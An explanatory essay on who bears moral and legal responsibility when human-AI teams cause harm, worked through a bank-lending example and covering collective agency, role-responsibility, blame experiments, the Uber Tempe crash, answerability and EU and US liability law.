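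If the bank releases the money as soon as both answers are in, she controlled only the finding on the papers, and she may have got that right. Nyholm's questions then lead to the manager who introduced the rule and could have suspended it. If he divided the questions without checking how accurate each member was, he is to blame for that, even though he never heard of this borrower. Whether the bank is also culpable for the loan itself depends on how directly a human has to be involved in the loan, which Storrs-Fox doesn't specify.

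### A department whose people never see a case

The credit department raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose its AI agents decide all 30,000 applications it receives each month, while its four people see only monthly totals. One agent discovers that applicants whose siblings have defaulted are riskier, and the department starts refusing them without any of the four people knowing.

Hanson would blame the people and AI agents as a whole. List would ask whether the department can recognise a moral objection to its refusals and act on it, even if AI agents do all the work involved. The department might qualify if complaints about unfair grounds reach an agent that can assess them and change the rule, but not if the agents only check whether refusals reduce losses. Hakli and Mäkelä would again blame only people. On Nyholm's account, the supervisor is the head of the department, who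 can switch the agents off but may see no reason to in the monthly totals.

If Storrs-Fox and Brown are right, the department may not be culpable for these refusals, because no human with moral grasp was involved in them. But humans could be involved without reading every file. Spending one minute on each file would take 500 hours a month, most of the working time of four people. Approving the *grounds* on which the agents may refuse a loan would take much less time. If the four people had reviewed a list of 40 proposed grounds, they would have judged the reason for every refusal without seeing any applicant's name, and they could have rejected the ground about brothers and sisters before it harmed anyone.

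Without such a list, the verdict depends on what we mean by saying that the department *could* have applied moral grasp. In a weak sense it could have, because any of the four people could have opened a file, but almost any organisation with readable files and an off switch would meet that condition. A more useful reading requires that someone with the power to reject an unfair ground would normally learn of it. The regulator can test this by planting applications that the agents will refuse on an unfair ground and checking whether any of the four people finds out in time.

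This condition gives a bank a perverse reason to keep its staff away from the files. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, points out that a group can cause its own moral incapacity. Incapacity exempts an agent from responsibility, so responsibility gaps can return even if we accept that groups are responsible agents. We don't usually accept this excuse from individuals. A driver who was too drunk to judge what he was doing is still to blame for getting drunk when he knew he would drive. The bank's managers likewise had moral grasp when they decided that nobody would see the cases, so the bank can be blamed for that decision even if it isn't to blame for each refusal.

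To prevent the problem instead of tracing blame afterwards, List proposes that regulators permit powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. Storrs-Fox would add that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of mixed groups with humans in the right places. For the credit department, this could mean that no AI agent may refuse a loan on a new ground until one of the four people has approved it.

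## Dividing responsibility among people, organisations and suppliers

Whether or not the lending team as a whole can deserve blame, the refused applicants need answers from particular people and companies. The regulator can identify those people and companies much faster if the bank assigned their duties before switching the system on and recorded what each of them did.

Porter and colleagues use the term role-responsibility for the tasks and duties that come with a position. The loan officer is role-responsible for ringing an employer about a doubtful payslip, even if nothing has gone wrong. Neglecting that duty doesn't by itself make her blameworthy. She must also have caused the harm, had control and been able to foresee it. A system can also do harm when everyone around it did their job properly. Porter and colleagues therefore criticise a UNESCO recommendation that responsibility for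 an AI system's decisions "should always ultimately be attributable" to people according to their roles.

On their account, an AI system can have tasks but no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. So if the bank gives the system the task of estimating repayment, it should also give a person the duty to check the estimates. Otherwise the estimates can be wrong without anyone having neglected a duty.

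### Assigning duties before use

List applies the three roles he uses for companies to AI systems too. People can be responsible for what a system does only to the extent that they have played one of them:

- **Carrying out.** They operate the system knowingly, willingly and without coercion.
- **Authorising.** They allow its use, for example as its owner, provider or regulator.
- **Designing.** They create the system or set the policies it follows.

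One party can have several roles. The bank authorises the lending system and also helps design it by setting the highest acceptable chance of default. A clerk who scans payslips has none of the roles, so she isn't responsible for the refusals, though her scans helped cause them.

The roles show who should have duties but not what those duties should be. Porter and colleagues give four tests for a fair duty: it should be clear, meet a real need, be achievable in practice, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Expecting a person to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds is impractical. "Officers are responsible for fair outcomes" is unclear. A duty to check every payslip is impractical if the officer has two minutes per file, and it conflicts with her other duties if the bank also sets her a daily quota.

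The bank could combine the roles and the tests like this:

1. List every decision that affects an application. Include those that nobody makes daily, such as the choice of training data and the release of an update.
2. For each decision, name who carries it out, who authorises it and who designed the method.
3. Write each duty as an action that someone else can check. "Recheck 200 refusals a month and compare the errors across groups" is checkable, but "monitor fairness" is not.
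4. Apply the four tests. If a duty fails, change the duty or the job.
5. For every task the AI system performs, name the person who tests how well it does so.
6. Record what the system received and produced, which version was running and what the officer saw. List recommends a similar device, the "ethical black box" proposed by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, which works like an aircraft's flight recorder.
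7. Name the person who will answer applicants' questions, and settle in the supplier's contract who pays for which errors.

For the lending team, the result might look like this:

| Party | Role | Duties | When it is to blame for wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | carries out | checks the papers, queries recommendations that don't fit the file | she had the time, information and authority to prevent a refusal and ignored the evidence |
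| Credit manager | authorises updates, designs the lending rule | tests each version on past files from every group, sets manageable workloads | he released an untested version or ignored the monthly figures |
| Bank's board | authorises | pays for the tests, sets targets that don't reward careless decisions | it refused the money or ignored warnings |
| Supplier | designs | looks for weaknesses, tells the bank about them and about updates | it hid a weakness or never looked for one |
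| Regulator | authorises, if the system needs its approval | sets standards and checks them | it approved the system despite clear evidence of a fault |
| AI system | none | none, only tasks | never, though it may have caused the refusals |

The EU AI Act will make some of these duties compulsory, such as having competent people oversee high-risk systems, but the bank still has to draw up the table itself. If two departments each think the other runs the monthly comparison, neither will run it, and the bank will be at fault.

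### Tracing responsibility after harm

Porter and colleagues illustrate their method with an imagined collision at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless cargo ship is heading for another vessel, but loses the connection before sending a command. The ship switches to steering itself. Salt has covered its cameras, so it doesn't detect the other vessel, and several sailors die in the collision.

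The investigator works back from the collision to the events that caused it and identifies the people and companies behind those events. The investigator only then asks who had which duties and who broke them. The operator's failure to send a command was a cause of the deaths, but the operator had no way to send one and so isn't to blame for it. The investigator then has to look at the communications company, the owner who had to maintain the cameras, and the manufacturer who should have expected salt at sea.

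The investigator also has to describe the event precisely. A radiologist may be responsible for acting on an AI's diagnosis, but not for the threshold at which the model flags an image. Similarly, "unfair lending" is too vague for the regulator to trace. Suppose an independent examiner finds 120 wrongful refusals in the affected group, and the bank's records show what went wrong in each:

| Error | Refusals |
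|---|---|
| The AI system underestimated repayment and the officer followed it | 70 |
| The officer wrongly judged the papers forged | 30 |
| Both errors occurred in the same file | 20 |

The system's error contributed to 90 refusals. The supplier had tested its overall accuracy but not its accuracy for each group, and the credit manager released the system without asking for such a test. If nothing in the individual files contradicted the estimates, the officer had no reason to question them.

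The officer's error contributed to 50 refusals. In 40 of these, the payslips were in a language she couldn't read, and the manager had turned down her request for a translation program. In the other 10, the file contained a letter from the employer confirming the salary, and she had time to read it but didn't.

The officer signed all 120 refusals, but she is to blame for only 10 of them. The supplier and the manager share the blame for 90, and the manager is also to blame for the 40 with untranslated payslips. These numbers add up to more than 120 because one refusal can be several people's fault. The regulator shouldn't divide blame into shares of a fixed total, although shares of the cost of compensation do have to add up to the total.

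### Whom people blame

People who hear about a bad decision rarely have such records. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people assign blame without them. The 1,801 online participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a serious or a minor error. Some read about a human working with an AI system and others about two humans. The descriptions didn't reveal which member had made the error. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members, with 100 meaning that the human in question was fully responsible. In some versions they imagined being that human, and in others they judged someone else.

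| Team's error | Human judged | Teamed with AI | Teamed with human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first study) | self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsified client finances | someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| Wrong file numbers | someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Loans too large to repay | self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| Discrimination (last study) | someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
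| Discrimination (last study) | self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The human got more responsibility in every comparison when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The paper's summary gives the range of differences as 7 to 14 points because it uses 65.6 instead of 64.6 for one of the averages. In the first study, people teamed with an AI put slightly less than half of the responsibility on themselves, but they assigned less to the AI than others assigned to a human colleague.

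Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it does. In the second study, participants assigned the human 12.2 points more responsibility on average when her teammate was an AI, and differences in perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of those points. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't predict how they divided responsibility. The evidence that autonomy is the cause is only suggestive, because participants rated autonomy after they assigned responsibility. Some may have decided that the human was at fault and then described her as freer.

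The experiments have other limits. Participants only imagined the situations, so nobody lost a loan or a job. The researchers shared their data and code, but they didn't preregister the studies by publishing their analysis plans in advance. All the scenarios were about bank loans. The sliders covered only the two team members, so participants couldn't blame the manager or the supplier.

Nyilasy and colleagues consider an equal split correct, since the descriptions gave no reason to suspect either member. But if AI systems can't be morally responsible, as Porter and colleagues hold, then assigning more responsibility to the human isn't obviously a mistake. Even so, the officer shouldn't bear all the responsibility that the AI can't, because much of it belongs to people the slider didn't include.

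In an experiment on driving, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023, *Intelligence brings responsibility*) described a driver with an AI assistant that could warn of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. People rated how responsible each was on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been switched off, and the assistant 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the active assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, they gave the driver and the assistant about equal credit. Participants treated the assistant as partly responsible even though they described it as a tool.

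Both results can be true because the comparisons differ. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an AI's help with one who didn't, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. A loan officer working with an AI may therefore get less blame than if she had worked alone, but more than if she had worked with a colleague. Nobody has yet compared all three arrangements in a single experiment on lending.

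Longin and colleagues also report that a warning device without AI didn't take responsibility away from the driver. This finding is less secure, because the driver's average rating fell by 17 points in that study too. The fall wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, but the study had only 194 participants.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) studied cases where it was clear who had made a mistake. One driver controlled the car and another monitored it, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one of them made a mistake that killed a pedestrian, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. People rated the blame of a machine driver at 57 out of 100 when a human was supposed to monitor it, but 68 when another machine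 was, although the driver had behaved the same way.

The size of this effect varied a lot. Humans got about 17 points more than machines in the first two studies, but only 2.6 more in the last, in which 2,000 people representative of the US population read realistic news reports. Awad and Levine warn that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly, and suggest that governments set safety standards instead of leaving them to the courts. The small effect in the last study is weak support for their warning about juries, which also hear evidence and instructions that these participants didn't. The findings give the regulator a better reason to distrust first reactions, including the bank's.

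### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails. The ethnographers' organisation EPIC explains that this protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". It can happen by accident or by design. Porter and colleagues describe a legal counterpart, the "liability sink", in which one person carries legal liability that others should share, often because she is the easiest to sue.

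In the best-known example, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but authorities quoted by Fox News said she was streaming a show on her phone. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to ABC15, the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed its terms.

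Prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court. Porter and colleagues conclude that Vasquez, who had certainly been negligent, was the only one to carry liability. That is right about criminal liability, but a settlement also costs a company money, even when it admits nothing. The settlement did not give a court the chance to examine Uber's part in public.

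The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly and for doing too little to supervise its drivers and counter their tendency to stop paying attention.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because Elish defines it by the person's limited control and Vasquez could have put her phone away. Her case shows that someone can deserve blame and still receive too much of it. The loan officer is in a similar position for the 10 files in which she ignored the employer's letter. If the bank disciplined her for all 120 refusals, she would be a crumple zone in the full sense for the other 110.

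One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine ten careful officers in her job, with the same two minutes and the same screen. If most would have signed the same refusals, the regulator should examine the job rather than her. If most would have caught the error, she bears some responsibility. The regulator can run this test with real officers and old files.

The blame experiments suggest that a bank could benefit from keeping a human in the process even if she adds no skill, because people will hold her more responsible than the software. The regulator should therefore ask which errors the bank expects her to catch and whether she has ever caught one.

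### Too many responsible people

The idea of a responsibility gap suggests that we may find too few responsible people when AI does harm. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that we will find too many. By responsibility he means answerability, which someone has if others can reasonably ask her to justify what she did. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she

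1. caused it or contributed to it, and
2. had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

A person can owe others an explanation for a harm without being at fault. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver would wrong the parents if he told them that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took.

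Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today but couldn't, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver likewise had a reason to protect pedestrians, and once his precautions have failed, the next best thing includes answering to the family. Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment the driver made.

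Many people involved with an AI system meet Kiener's two conditions. In one of his examples, Carol's software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and makes a car speed up. Dan has fitted the car with tyres that save fuel but grip poorly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it, because responsibility isn't divided into shares. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer but doesn't remove it.

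Kiener does exclude from responsibility people whose contribution never took effect. Suppose the bank has a second fraud filter that would have refused an applicant, but the first system refused him before the filter ran. The people behind the second filter aren't answerable for his refusal. If both systems had refused him at the same time, the people behind both would be answerable.

This abundance of responsibility causes a practical problem. If 15 people at the bank and the supplier contributed to the 120 wrongful refusals, and each had to answer to every applicant, they would have to give 1,800 explanations. Kiener describes a dilemma in which it is impractical to hold everyone answerable, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few.

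Kiener's argument doesn't show that responsibility gaps never occur. Those who worry about gaps are mostly concerned with blame, and 15 people can each owe an explanation while none of them deserves much blame. He replies that once people answer for harm in a fair and workable way, it is unclear why we would still need blame unless their answers reveal a fault. This is plausible for an accident nobody could have prevented. It is less satisfying when many small faults add up to a serious wrong, because the applicants may hear 15 honest answers and still feel that nobody has taken responsibility for the overall wrong.

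The dilemma is easier to escape than Kiener suggests, at least for a bank. The choice of whom to ask first isn't arbitrary if it follows from their roles. The bank received the applications, holds the records and can reverse the refusals, so the applicants should go to the bank, and the bank should go to its supplier. Kiener also thinks people can take responsibility by declaring that they do, so that others can fairly hold them answerable. The bank can arrange this before the system goes live by naming someone to answer applicants. But unless that person can demand information from the supplier and correct decisions, they will be another crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they can't control.

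### Treating the pair as one in law

Tracing every error takes records and time, and an applicant who sues the bank may have neither. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose rules that would avoid the need to do so. When software acts on its own for a person or company, that person or company would be liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. When many systems interact so closely that nobody can find the source of a harm, a common fund would pay for it. Between these cases are "hybrids", in which a human and an algorithm work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The law would treat a hybrid as a collective enterprise.

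Under such a rule, an applicant would have to show that the officer and the system together made a decision that a competent lender wouldn't have made, and that it harmed him. He wouldn't have to show which of them went wrong. The companies behind the pair would pay him, and could then argue among themselves about how much each owed.

This treats the human-AI pair as a single decision maker only to compare its decisions with a standard, without claiming that the pair is an agent. List reports a reviewer's related suggestion that a court could find that an AI system acted unreasonably and make the company using it pay. This would be possible even though the system has no grasp of morality, because negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard.

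List suggests strict liability as a backup for systems that can't be responsible agents. Owners or operators would pay for any harm the system did, even if nobody was at fault, which would encourage them to make it safer and to buy insurance. This works well for a car that hits someone but less well for loans, because a correct refusal also disappoints the applicant, and the bank shouldn't have to pay for that. A court needs a standard for telling wrongful refusals from correct ones, and the rule for hybrids would supply it.

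The proposed hybrid rule has a drawback. If applicants never have to identify the error, the bank may pay them without fixing its cause. The bank still needs the tracing procedure to recover money from the supplier and prevent further wrongful refusals. The rule would help applicants most where a bank and an outside supplier blame each other, and least where one company employs the officer and runs the software, because that company is often already liable.

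### The law in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closest to strict liability for AI. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by a defective system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

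Under a provision that suits human-AI teams particularly well, a manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even if another person's mistake contributed to the injury alongside a defect in the product. For example, if a defective diagnostic system misses a tumour and a doctor accepts the result, the patient can claim the whole amount from the system's manufacturer.

The refused loan applicants get little from this directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have been more relevant, because it dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's output. The European Commission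 proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Applicants in the EU must therefore rely mainly on national liability law and anti-discrimination rules.

Data protection law also helps people affected by automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just because someone at the bank formally has the last word, such as an officer who signs every recommendation unread.

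The most important US case concerns hiring. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday and was rejected each time. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplied the software and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed their traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025, the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

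These rulings in Mobley v. Workday allow applicants to sue a supplier directly, not only the organisation that made the final decision. They don't establish that the software discriminated, which Workday denies. In Harper v. Sirius XM, filed in 2025, a rejected applicant sued the employer that had used a screening tool. An applicant who doesn't know whether the software or the recruiter rejected him may have reason to sue both.

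The agency theory depends on how much of the decision the software makes. A supplier whose system rejects applicants without anyone looking at them is more exposed to liability than one whose system only makes a recommendation. Mobley's case concerns employment law, so it doesn't bind a court hearing a claim about loans. But a refused borrower could make the same argument. The evidence would be the bank's logs, which show how often an officer opened the file before the refusal went out.
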